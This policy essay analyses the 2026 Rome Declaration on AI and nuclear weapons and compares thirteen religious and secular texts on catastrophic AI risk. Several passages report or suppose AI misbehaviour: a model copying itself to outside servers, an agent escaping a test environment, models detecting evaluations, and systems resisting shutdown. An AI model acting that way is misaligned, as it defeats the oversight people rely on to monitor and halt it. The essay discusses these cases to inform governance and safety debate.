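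At the launch on 25 May, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah asked religious communities, governments and others to take AI as seriously as the pope had, according to Catholic World Report's *Anthropic co-founder points to 3 ethical challenges of AI* (2026). In his speech, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah and compared AI with nuclear weapons, recalling the Church's work for disarmament. He also compared it with nuclear energy, saying that both must serve everyone. The comparison with energy fits his view better, because he wants people to share AI rather than abolish it.

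### The Assembly and its authors

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' organisation that opposes nuclear weapons, initiated the meeting with an existing assembly of laureates, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). They met at the Vatican because the Church favours abolishing nuclear weapons and because of the pope's encyclical. The co-sponsors included the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and two Catholic universities (Mares, *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*).

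The 30 laureates who joined some 20 AI specialists at the meeting included prize-winning organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026), so fewer than 30 were individuals. Djinis's *The pope, AI and nuclear war* names former presidents of Colombia and Costa Rica, a Google DeepMind scientist and OpenAI's former head of policy research among the participants.

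Several cardinals addressed the meeting. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that religious leaders came from several faiths, but the press coverage is mostly about Catholics. One exception is Yoshiyuki Nagaoka of Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist organisation that has campaigned against autonomous weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), an IPS article produced in collaboration with Soka Gakkai, he describes an 86-year-old Japanese woman who asked ChatGPT, instead of her family, for advice on whether to end her husband's life support. Nagaoka did not condemn her. His example is about how people use today's chatbots, not about nuclear command.

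Political, scientific and religious leaders discussed the drafting in working groups, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026). Some of the text already existed, since Clarke quotes a sentence about "an equally dangerous AI race" from the organisers' preparatory material, and the same sentence is in the final text.

It is also unclear who signed. ANU reports that the laureates present signed at Rome's city hall on 16 July, while Angelus News reports more than 200 signatories. If ANU is right, the AI companies' employees took part in the meeting that adopted the text but did not sign it. Neither source reports that any company endorsed it.

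The Rome Declaration has little religious content. Pope Leo provided the occasion for it and some of its language. It cites his call for an "unarmed and disarming peace" and supports efforts in the spirit of his encyclical, but it doesn't mention God or scripture. Its closing appeal comes from a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, a famous critic of religion.

### Self-improving AI that people can halt

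The Rome Declaration's strongest demand on advanced AI is that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt the systems.

AI research involves choosing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment, interpreting the result and deciding what to train next. In a fully automated loop, AI systems would do all of this, including training a successor that starts the next round. Each round could be faster than the last because a more capable system would be running it. If staff took a week to notice a fault, the system responsible might already have designed several others.

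To monitor such a loop, people would need records of what the systems did and a way to understand them. There would be far too many records for people to read, so a company would probably use other AI systems to check them, and these could miss the same faults. To halt the loop, a company would need to be able to cut off the computers and to know that no copy was running elsewhere. The Rome Declaration calls for both abilities to be in place before the process starts, which is stricter than a promise to intervene when something goes wrong.

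The term "fully-automated" weakens the demand, because a company could argue that the rule doesn't apply as long as one researcher approves each training run. The company in the earlier example, whose model helped design its successor and then copied itself to outside servers, might not have broken the rule, because its staff still did part of the work. The Rome Declaration also doesn't specify who would judge whether the means of monitoring and halting are good enough. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is stricter, because it forbids systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, even if someone is monitoring them.

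The demand still gets the highest grade for loss of control. It arguably gets the same grade for AGI and superintelligence. The Rome Declaration uses neither term, but a system that could do all AI research unaided would be close to AGI.

### A slowdown that rivals can check

The Rome Declaration asks governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" through shared mechanisms, such as verification and evaluations. Angelus News reported this as a call on governments and corporations to slow AI development, but the declaration asks only for the means to slow it. It doesn't say how much slower development should be, for how long, or who would decide.

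Verification matters because a company or country that slows down alone gives its rivals a lead. Each might agree to slow down if it could confirm that the others had agreed too. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare its power use with what the owner declared.

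Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder, because the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A better training method can also make up for fewer chips, and an inspector could not detect it from outside.

Nuclear arms limits are easier to verify than limits on AI. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to the Assembly, Kimball (2026), the head of the Arms Control Association, proposes freezing missile launchers at their current numbers, fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia. Countries could check such a freeze from a distance, whereas an AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy.

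Evaluations would show what a model can do, and a slowdown agreement could make the next step depend on the results. For example, a developer might have to stop if tests showed that its model could resist a shutdown. The company's own staff have the best access but also a stake in the outcome, whereas outside evaluators are more independent but see only what the company lets them see. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues describe, which is a problem for both groups.

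### AI in nuclear command

The Rome Declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Several nuclear powers already say the same. Kimball cites official accounts of a November 2024 meeting at which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and reports in which the United States and Russia told a 2026 conference that people remain involved in these decisions. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states that had not yet published such policies to do so. The declaration's principle adds little to these promises, though a treaty would make them binding.

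Kimball says that keeping a human in the loop is "clearly insufficient" because AI can shape a decision long before a president makes it. The table lists some of the dangers he describes.

| Task | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing an attack | Combine data from many sources into one picture | Leaders trust a picture that rests on errors or on data an enemy has corrupted |
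| Tracking enemy forces | Follow nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air | A country that fears losing its weapons fires first |
| Choosing a response | Offer a menu of targets within minutes | Leaders under stress trust the computer over their own judgment |
| Linking command systems | Connect nuclear and conventional operations | A country mistakes a cyberattack on its conventional forces for an attack on its nuclear ones |

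In each case a president could personally approve the launch and still be acting on a false picture.

The proposed treaty would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. This is narrower than the ban on AI in launch systems that Mares describes, because it permits careful use, and every government will consider its own use careful. Kimball's limits are clearer. He would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from the authority to launch, and bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans.

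*Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin's commentary for the European Leadership Network, adds some minimum conditions for human control. Gryazin says leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it, and have the time and authority to disregard it. He also cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. He says the breach shows why barriers are needed as well as assurances about a model's behaviour, though it doesn't show that a model could break into nuclear command.

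Emelia Probasco, who once operated Tomahawk missiles for the US military, told the Assembly that human control also depends on training, exercises and oversight. A country that won't pay for these "has already delegated the decision to the machine", she said in remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She was more hopeful than Kimball about AI's benefits, saying that if it gathers evidence faster, officers can use the time saved to think, provided the military doesn't use that time to attack sooner.

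The Rome Declaration asks nuclear states to lengthen decision times and move away from "launch-on-warning", the practice of firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before any land. These two less noticed demands may be more useful than the treaty. Leaders who plan to launch on warning have only minutes to decide, which makes fast AI advice attractive. They would need that advice less if they could wait.

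The Rome Declaration also calls for "fail-safe reviews", in which each state checks whether its safeguards against a mistaken or unauthorised launch still work once it has added AI. A government can start a review immediately, without negotiating with other governments.

The declaration makes no demand about autonomous weapons other than nuclear ones, so it earns the highest grade only for nuclear weapons. Its publicity was broader. *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI* (Lubov, 2026) gives it a long title that includes autonomous weapons, and the Assembly held a panel on "killer robots".

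### Liability for a model's published principles

The Rome Declaration calls for AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be "responsible and liable" for whether the models follow them. Anthropic already publishes such a document, Claude's constitution. Liability would make a document like this work more like a warranty. Suppose a company states in its principles that its model will not help anyone attack a power station, but the model does. The station's owner might then have to prove only that the model broke the published principles and that this caused the damage, not that the company was careless.

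No developer can promise that a model will adhere perfectly to its principles, for the reason Leo gives when he calls AI systems "cultivated". A company can train a model towards its principles but cannot install them like a rule in ordinary software. Strict liability would therefore make companies pay for some failures they could not have prevented. This would give them a reason to delay releasing a model until they understood it better, but also a reason to promise less, because a company that publishes only the principle "be helpful" could hardly be caught breaking it.

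Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum that every company's principles must meet. The declaration comes close to setting one when it asks that AI respect international law and human rights, but it doesn't propose liability for violations. Leo XIV goes further and wants open discussion of the ethical frameworks themselves, because otherwise the people who control AI will impose their own morality through it.

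Liability is weakest against the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

### Survival, without a number

The Rome Declaration does not prohibit superintelligence, unlike the appeal to the pope that a group met at the Vatican to write ten months earlier. The declaration would allow a company to build a superintelligent system if the company could monitor and halt it.

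The Rome Declaration lists "ungoverned AI" with nuclear weapons among "existential threats", and ends by saying that the survival of present and future generations is at stake. This names extinction from AI, but only barely. The same sentence calls for a "digital commons" of data on these threats, a demand too vague to check.

The Rome Declaration doesn't estimate how likely these dangers are. Even on nuclear war, the participants described the danger differently. Kimball said that the risk was greater than at any point since the end of the Cold War, while the chair of IPPNW's board said that it had "never been greater", which would make it at least as great as during the Cuban missile crisis. Agreeing on a number for AI would have been even harder, because there is no record of past near-misses to compare with. But without estimates, readers can't tell which danger the drafters consider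 larger. The demands on nuclear weapons are far more detailed than those on AI, probably because of who organised the meeting and how long they have worked on nuclear weapons.

### What faith groups said in August

Truthout published Letman's (2026) article *Faith Leaders Collectively Raise Alarm as AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems Merge* for the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The article is based mainly on separate interviews, although its headline suggests a joint statement.

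One is with John Wester, the Catholic archbishop of Santa Fe, whose parishioners include employees of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. He criticises nuclear deterrence and wants more interfaith dialogue, but none of his quoted remarks is about AI. Another is with Anna Ikeda, who represents Soka Gakkai International at the UN on disarmament. She asks whether people will let AI take hold of "our capacity to destroy to a degree that we cannot even control". This alludes to loss of control, though her subject is weapons. Letman also reports that Soka Gakkai International, the World Council of Churches and Pax Christi International are working against the use of AI in targeting. Neither Wester nor Ikeda mentions self-improving AI or a slowdown, the two subjects on which the Rome Declaration goes furthest.

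Representatives of more than 100 faith organisations had signed the *Joint Interfaith Statement* (2026) that spring, before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The statement calls for verifiable reductions and a moratorium on new warheads, and for children to grow up free of the "threat of extinction". It doesn't mention AI. Religious groups are evidently willing to write about extinction and make specific demands when the danger comes from nuclear weapons, which they have opposed since 1945.

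### Since the Assembly

Disarmament groups and AI researchers have responded differently to the declaration. IPPNW's press release is about abolishing nuclear weapons and the danger of AI in nuclear command systems, and it leaves out the slowdown and recursive self-improvement. Probasco thought the best result was "less the Nobel Laureate declaration and more the discussion it prompts". Gryazin called the declaration a useful starting point and advised governments not to wait for a treaty, saying they could begin by testing their crisis hotlines and agreeing on how to communicate about incidents involving AI.

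The closest thing to an industry response came about two weeks later, when, Clarke reports, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that they "could be close to automating AI research" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. Clarke calls the request vague, but it concerns the same two subjects as the declaration's demands on self-improvement and a slowdown.

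The signatories work on these systems and already knew about the danger before the meeting in Italy. Charles Camosy, a Catholic theologian who has attended several meetings at Anthropic, told Djinis that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since called for a slowdown. He described the link with the pope's efforts as "correlation rather than proof of causation".

Governments have done less. Clarke's September account doesn't name one that had taken up the proposed treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) announced a policy briefing in Washington for 11 September, with the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre. It also cites an NBC News report on the Pentagon's review of its nuclear strategy. The official in charge of the review wants to rely less on plans for a massive strike against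 an enemy's arsenal, which Kimball would welcome. But the official also wants more "credible" options for fighting a regional nuclear war, whereas the laureates had asked governments to reduce the role of nuclear weapons.

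## Why some texts name catastrophic risk and others do not

The table below grades thirteen texts on the same scale as before. "Demand" is short for the highest grade, "named with a specific demand". The four weapons texts share a row because their grades hardly differ, and "(mixed)" marks the mixed statements.

| Text | AGI or superintelligence | Loss of control | Autonomous weapons | Extinction | Present harms |
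|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weapons texts, 2014–2026 | Absent | Alluded to at most | Demand | Absent | Named at most |
| Rome Call, 2020 | Alluded to | Absent | Absent | Absent | Demand |
| Hiroshima Addendum, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Demand |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 (mixed) | Demand | Demand | Demand | Alluded to | Demand |
| Joint Statement, October 2025 | Demand | Demand | Demand | Absent | Demand |
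| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 (mixed) | Demand | Demand | Absent | Named, in the preamble only | Absent |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 (mixed) | Demand | Demand | Demand, for weapons of mass destruction only | Alluded to | Demand |
| G20 Interfaith Forum recommendations, 2026 | Absent | Alluded to | Demand | Absent | Demand |
| Port Louis Resolution, June 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
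| Rome Declaration, July 2026 (mixed) | Demand | Demand | Demand, for nuclear weapons only | Named | Named |

Five of the thirteen texts contain a demand about superintelligence, and the same five contain one about loss of control. This is partly because a rule such as "not until it is controllable" counts as a demand about both. Religious leaders themselves issued only one of the five, the Joint Statement.

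Every text that names superintelligence also makes a demand about it. This is surprising, because a statement of concern is easier to sign than a prohibition, and one would expect several groups to have expressed only concern. Apparently, the subject tends to be raised by people who already have a rule in mind, rather than by drafters who work towards it gradually.

Only two of the five texts name extinction, and none makes a demand about it. One probable reason is that a conditional rule lets people with different fears sign the same sentence. Someone who expects superintelligence to destroy jobs and someone who expects it to kill everyone can both say "not yet", but a sentence about extinction would require the first to endorse the second's forecast. Benanti and colleagues, who wrote the September appeal, had this problem because they included both Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the 2023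 extinction warning, and Abeba Birhane, who studies bias.

The table gives little support to the common criticism that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that are already happening. Three of the five texts with a demand about superintelligence also make demands about present harms, and the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's Rome Declaration lists job losses, cyberattacks and information warfare before self-improving AI. The exception is the Statement on Superintelligence, which is one sentence long.

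### Did later drafters simply know more?

The Rome Call's early date excuses its failure to mention extinction, but not its omission of autonomous weapons. The interfaith campaign against these weapons was already six years old, and Richardson (2026) notes in *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm* that a Southern Baptist commission had published twelve articles on AI in 2019, covering everything "from work to war".

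The Hiroshima Addendum goes less far than the Rome Call in discussing the larger dangers, although Benanti presented it more than a year after the extinction warning. This is evidence against the idea that drafters wrote more about these dangers as they learned more.

Levin writes in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical* that the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) mentioned both AGI and catastrophic risk, but *Magnifica Humanitas*, published sixteen months later, explicitly mentions neither. The omission surprised him because he thinks AGI is probably no more than ten years away. Pope Leo himself had said in September 2025 that people should take concerns about AI going rogue seriously.

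The encyclical may omit catastrophic risk less because of its date than because of its model, Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIV signed it on that letter's 135th anniversary, as Omnes' *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV* (2026) points out. *Rerum Novarum* responded to the Industrial Revolution and dealt with working conditions, workers' rights and unions. A pope who takes it as his model will naturally look for exploited workers and concentrated wealth, and AI involves a good deal of both. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) led with inequality, democracy and the power of Big Tech.

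The texts from 2026 also differ too much for date to be the main explanation. Religions for Peace adopted the Port Louis Resolution in late June, about three weeks before the laureates adopted the Rome Declaration. The Port Louis Resolution mentions none of the four larger risks, while the Rome Declaration names or makes demands about all of them, at least in relation to nuclear weapons.

Publication date seems to matter. All five texts in the table that make a demand about superintelligence appeared in the ten months from September 2025. But the Future of Life Institute's religious outreach was well under way by then, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of the institute's campaign.

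### Eleven religions and two

Leaders of eleven religions have signed the Rome Call, which mentions hardly any of the larger risks, while leaders of two religions adopted the red line on superintelligence. Statements may lose controversial content as more religions join. Consistent with this, IBM's Francesca Rossi told Religion News Service, Christian Today's source, that nothing in the Rome Call takes the point of view of one specific religion.

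The range of religions involved can't explain why the original text left out the larger risks in 2020, when a Catholic archbishop was the only religious signatory. It could still explain why the organisers didn't add those risks to the 2024 Addendum, when they had many delegations to satisfy.

Statements by single religions also help test whether compromise explains why interfaith texts leave out extinction, because their drafters don't have to accommodate another religion's theology. If compromise is the reason, these statements should mention extinction more often. Richardson read a range of them and was impressed by how similar they were. The recurring concerns she lists are warfare, unequal access to AI, effects on young people, privacy and religious freedom. In her summary, the Southern Baptists' resolution of June 2023, adopted just after the extinction warning, calls for honesty and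 human dignity and warns against deception and unjust gain. Richardson says her selection is only illustrative, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that many churches leave out extinction without pressure from other religions.

Secular organisations agree on a similar list. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examined the themes of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and research institutions, including the European Union, China, Google and Tencent. He found that they converge on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety, accountability and human dignity, among other values. His list comes from an interpretive reading of keywords and doesn't measure how much space each theme gets. The list also includes "long-term responsibility", so principles with broad support can express concern about the future if the wording is general. The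 breadth of agreement is therefore a better explanation for why some texts are vague about catastrophic risk than for why others don't mention it.

In the Financial Times' *How the Catholic Church views AI*, Benanti writes that such different religions signed because they share concerns about how AI will affect humanity. Those concerns could easily have included humanity's survival.

### Who was in the room

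The best predictor of whether a text makes a demand about superintelligence is whether people already worried about it helped write the text. AI researchers or campaigners with this worry helped write the September appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, the Pro-Human AI Declaration and the Rome Declaration. AI specialists also attended the summit that produced the Joint Statement, and that statement's red line very probably shares a source with the September appeal. The other eight texts make no demand about superintelligence.

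In LeggeZero, one of the September drafters describes a French AI safety researcher on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters, who wanted the company's chief executive to commit to a moratorium on frontier systems. The drafter was at the Vatican at the time, preparing for a workshop on AI and fraternity. He already knew, without hearing it from theologians, that some people considered frontier AI an emergency.

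The G20 Interfaith Forum's paper is the main exception. Will Jones of the Future of Life Institute wrote it with Richardson, but their recommendations leave out the prohibition the institute advocates. Having a campaigner among the writers is evidently not enough to get a prohibition into the text, at least when they are addressing a government that promotes AI.

Having companies among the signatories probably affects whether a text prohibits development much more than whether it mentions a danger. Companies have an obvious reason to resist a prohibition, but heads of AI companies signed the 2023 warning about extinction. The Port Louis Resolution needed no company's approval and still mentions none of the larger risks.

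The scientists may have put catastrophic risk into the text, or the organisers may have invited them because they wanted it there. Organisers who already worry about superintelligence are more likely to invite such scientists. Benanti assembled the September group himself, and the physicians who initiated the Castel Gandolfo meeting had spent decades warning about human extinction from other causes.

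### Harms close to home

Nearly every text in the table covers present harms because religious leaders know people whom AI has already harmed, but do not yet know anyone harmed by a loss of control over superintelligence. This may also explain why some clergy have a narrower interest in AI. In *AI's Religious and Policy Implications*, a Council on Foreign Relations webinar for religious leaders, Noreen Herzfeld, who has degrees in computer science and theology, complains that when people hear she is giving a talk on religion and AI, they assume it will be about using AI in worship services.

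But how near a harm is doesn't explain the gaps in the other columns. The campaigners of 2014 wanted to ban weapons that they said did not yet exist. The leaders who adopted the red line on superintelligence in Rome did so before anyone had built it, though they were also very worried about existing products. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025) covered their summit mainly as a story about biased chatbots and the sexual abuse of children. Tyler Deaton, whose foundation organised the summit, told the newspaper that atheists help pay for the foundation's work because they want models to be "faith-neutral" too.

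Nuclear weapons are an even clearer counterexample. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, yet faith organisations still write about extinction from them. Hiroshima showed people what the danger looks like, and AI has no equivalent. How easily people can imagine a harm may matter more than how close it is.

### An old commandment and a new judgement

Nine of the thirteen texts make a demand about weapons, including two that cover only nuclear weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Religions have had rules about killing for thousands of years, so a theologian assessing an autonomous weapon can start from existing criteria, as Herzfeld does with Christian just war theory. She lists conditions such as just cause, last resort, proportionality and the protection of civilians, and notes that Islamic rules of war also protect non-combatants and require proportionality. When she applies these conditions,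 she reaches two objections that the interfaith campaigners also raise, that the weapons could make war too easy and leave nobody responsible for war crimes.

No religion has a comparable list for deciding whether a company may train a more capable model. A judgement about superintelligence depends on technical forecasts that experts dispute, and a bishop may reasonably hesitate to endorse one. The G20 Interfaith Forum's recommendations fit this explanation well, since the drafters knew both arguments and adopted only the one about weapons.

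The explanation doesn't fully account for the texts that omit weapons, because an old rule makes a demand easier to write but doesn't guarantee that anyone will write it. Participants in Hiroshima could all draw on the commandment against killing, and they heard Pope Francis's request, published by the Vatican (2024), for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, but they left it out of the Addendum. The Port Louis Resolution also omits weapons, even though a discussion paper had already raised them.

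Religious leaders can also address superintelligence without making a forecast of their own, since with a conditional red line they are only asking developers to wait. At the webinar with Herzfeld, Curtis Baxter of the American Association for the Advancement of Science compared the present with the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists discussed how to limit the risks of recombinant DNA. The scientists were cautious because they didn't know how dangerous the experiments were.

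### If AI is only a tool

Many religious writers hold that AI is a tool and can never be a moral subject. The Southern Baptist commission wrote in 2019 that technology cannot have moral agency or responsibility. *Antiqua et Nova*, in a passage Richardson quotes, says that of a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent". On this view, a moral agent freely chooses and accepts the consequences. A machine does neither, so responsibility always belongs to the people who build and use it.

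This belief directs attention towards people's conduct and away from what a system might do by itself. Jasjit Singh, a Sikh scholar whom Richardson also quotes, says that the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, emphasises a person's intention in using a tool. Examining intention makes sense when a government buys surveillance software. It helps less with a loss of control, because the outcome then no longer depends on what the user intended.

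The belief that AI isn't a moral agent also doesn't imply that AI is safe. A virus has no conscience and makes no free choices, but it can still kill people who try to stop it. A machine could likewise act against human interests without being morally guilty.

Herzfeld sees AI as a tool and starts from human sin. She argues that every tool amplifies something in its users, including their untruths, sloth and anger. But she also warns that AI with its own agency in war could speed up fighting until people can no longer take part in the decisions, a control problem that an AI safety researcher would recognise.

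Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University who spoke alongside her, rejects the tool view. She thinks technology extends biological life and that people are wrong to treat it as something outside themselves. She regards humans as a still-evolving species and says people are "already post human, in many ways". This makes extinction harder to define, because a humanity that had changed beyond recognition might count as its own successor. But Delio doesn't welcome every such change. She asks what in human beings is worth preserving, and says technological development "really does need to slow down".

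### Idols and rival creeds

The biblical argument against idols compares the maker with the thing made. Inside the Vatican's *Vatican on AI* (2025) quotes a passage from the Book of Wisdom about a man who worships objects he has made, though he is better than they are "since he has life, but they never have". By this argument, a superintelligent machine could outperform every human being and still rank below all of them, because the ranking depends on life, not ability.

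A believer who considers superintelligence an idol could draw either of two conclusions about policy. People who fear it may seem almost as mistaken as people who adore it, since both treat a lifeless object as a kind of god. Or the attempt to build an idol may be a good reason to stop the builders. The leaders in Rome evidently made the second connection, because their refusal to worship AI appears just before their red line in the extracts published by Christian Daily.

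Some religious writers describe the whole debate about superintelligence as a rival religion. Woodward's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) introduces a podcast about a "theology of sorts" in Silicon Valley, where some people expect AI to overcome death and others expect the end of civilisation. Herzfeld says that transhumanists want to use AI as a shortcut to what religion has promised, such as eternal life. Delio quotes a maxim that technology will fulfil what religion promises, though she thinks religions should respond by updating some of their teachings.

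If the belief that AI could cause extinction is part of another creed, a rabbi or an imam has little reason to repeat it. This could partly explain why some interfaith statements don't mention extinction. It doesn't show that the danger is unreal, because people can hold a true belief for quasi-religious reasons. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI system might resist a shutdown, regardless of their own beliefs about the afterlife.

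### The end of the world and God's care for it

Many believers expect God to bring history to an end, and some may conclude that an AI company cannot end it before he does. If they trust God to look after the world, they may also feel justified in worrying about injustice and leaving humanity's survival to him. No text in the table contains this argument, so it is only a guess about what some drafters had in mind.

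Belief in providence also can't be the whole explanation, because religions with the same beliefs about providence have warned about extinction from nuclear weapons for decades. Someone can trust God to care for the world and still think people have a duty not to destroy it.

Beliefs about the end of the world can also make people more alarmed. In 2024, Patriarch Kirill of Moscow warned of apocalyptic risks from AI. Such warnings may make other religious leaders reluctant to mention extinction, since they could sound as if they were announcing the last days. A scientist who mentions it in a mixed statement doesn't have that problem.

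### Powerful newcomers

Younas argues that fear of AI as a dangerous new species is largely a Western story. In other traditions, he writes, powerful beings appear, live among people and later withdraw or change without threatening humanity's existence. He cites Islamic teaching about the Mahdi and the Dajjal, who have immense power but appear within a divine plan. He adds that Confucians ask whether power is embedded in ethical relationships, and that many African and Indigenous American traditions treat spiritual forces as partners with mutual obligations. People raised on such stories might respond to advanced AI with humility and moral reflection, where others would panic.

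This usefully corrects the assumption that all cultures imagine AI in the same way, but some of the examples are poor. One is the Dajjal, the great deceiver of Muslim tradition, from whom Muslims pray for protection. Younas also mentions the dinosaurs to show that powerful forms of life can come and go without a moral apocalypse, but the worry about AI is that humans would be the ones to disappear. His broader argument is about how people interpret a powerful newcomer, so it doesn't establish what the newcomer will do to them. Younas himself says that legitimate risks should not be dismissed.

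The cases give his explanation little support. Catholics and technology companies wrote the Rome Call before any Asian religion had signed it. The bluntest mention of human extinction at an interfaith event came from Chris Scammell of the Buddhism & AI Initiative. The G20 Interfaith Forum's drafters did find more worry about existential risk among Buddhists influenced by Western thought than among some in the East. That is some evidence that culture matters, but it also shows that one religion can contain both views.

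### Religious reasons to take extinction seriously

The duty of stewardship offers the most direct religious argument for preventing extinction. *Antiqua et Nova* opens with the biblical calling to "till" and "keep" the earth, and the Jewish and Christian leaders in Rome wrote of a responsibility to steward "our humanity and our world". Stewards look after something that belongs to someone else and must answer for losing it, even through carelessness. They don't need to be certain of harm before acting on signs of danger, which answers the objection that nobody can predict what superintelligence will do.

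Another argument concerns future generations. Leo XIV writes in *Magnifica Humanitas* that solidarity requires people to give up some immediate benefits for the sake of others in the future, and Levin quotes him applying this to decisions about algorithms and AI. Leo doesn't mention extinction, but it is the extreme case of his principle, since it would leave no future generations. Levin believes that AGI and catastrophic risk raise "qualitatively new moral challenges", and wants another encyclical on them before AGI arrives. He also reads Leo's call to disarm AI as direct support for international work on AGI safety, which is generous because the document never mentions AGI.

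Belief in sin can also support caution. Herzfeld quotes Luther's teaching that people are justified and sinful at the same time, and asks, "Technology evolves, but do we?" She says that people could use AI to destroy themselves and each other. If human nature doesn't improve along with human tools, people will keep making mistakes, and it is unwise to give them a technology that allows none. This argument doesn't assume that AI has a will of its own, so people who insist that AI is only a tool can accept it.

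Scammell's Buddhist comparison of a language model to a dreamer implies that a model could resist shutdown without being conscious or evil. At the same webinar, Wadsworth reports, the moderator Audrey Kitagawa argued that religious communities have spent thousands of years wrestling with risk and what it means to be human.

All these arguments face the same difficulty. Stewardship and concern for the future also favour curing diseases, and delaying AI could lead to deaths if it would have helped find the cures. To weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe, people need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and they can't get one from theology. Religious thinkers who take extinction seriously have to rely on scientists for this estimate, which may be why the subject appears so often in texts that scientists helped to write.

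### What thirteen texts can settle

Drafters' existing worries about superintelligence explain most of the pattern in the superintelligence column, and old rules about killing help explain why demands about weapons are more common. A text's date matters only as a threshold. Breadth can't explain the original Rome Call, and the nearness of present harms can't explain the Joint Statement, though both factors probably affect how much space a subject gets.

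Intended audience gets too little attention as an explanation for why some texts name catastrophic risk and others do not. Jones and Scammell both contributed to the G20 Interfaith Forum's paper, and at the Forum's webinar a few weeks later they spoke about catastrophic risk far more openly than the paper does in its recommendations to governments. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the paper's reticence.

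Other explanations are impossible to separate. Many religions and several companies backed the Rome Call by the time of the Addendum, so nobody can tell which group kept the larger risks out. The five texts with demands about superintelligence all appeared after AI had become much more capable and after the Future of Life Institute had begun its religious outreach, and all involved AI specialists. Any one of these three conditions could have been decisive, or all three may have been necessary.

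The sample also has fewer independent cases than texts. The September appeal, the Joint Statement, the Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration share people and wording, so they are closer to one case than four. The Rome Call and its Addendum have the same organiser, and the weapons texts come from an overlapping group of campaigners. That leaves about six independent cases to test at least five explanations, so a single new text could change how the explanations rank.

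Among the thirteen texts, no broad group of religious leaders writing without AI scientists or their campaigns names extinction from AI. A new text in which such a group did so would be the most informative. The theological reasons are even harder to test, because drafters publish what they agreed on and rarely record why they left something out.

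## Could religious forums serve as a venue for frontier AI safety?

By late 2026 many of the people building frontier AI wanted a way to slow it down, but none of them could do it alone. In their July letter, AI company employees wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). In November Anthropic's chief executive proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human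 control" (Thorbecke, 2026).

A useful venue would have to meet at least one of five needs. Rival companies need somewhere to talk, because no lab can risk slowing down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Politicians need public pressure before they will restrain a profitable industry, and governments need norms they can adopt. The United States and China need a channel. Everyone needs technical verification, since the employees want a slowdown that others can check, according to Notebookcheck. The agreement between Trump and Xi also shows the need for verification. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

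### Getting rivals to talk

The Minerva Dialogues, closed conferences that the Vatican has held in Rome since 2016, are the longest-running example of a religious body bringing technology leaders together. The Atlantic's *Priests and theologians want to shape the future of AI* gives the fullest account of them. The first took place at Santa Maria sopra Minerva, the church in whose convent Galileo was forced to recant. Éric Salobir, a French priest who helped found the dialogues, went to California to invite the investor Reid Hoffman, who has since recruited other AI executives. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Microsoft's Kevin Scott have attended. Religion News Service reports that the group has no website and follows the Chatham House rule.

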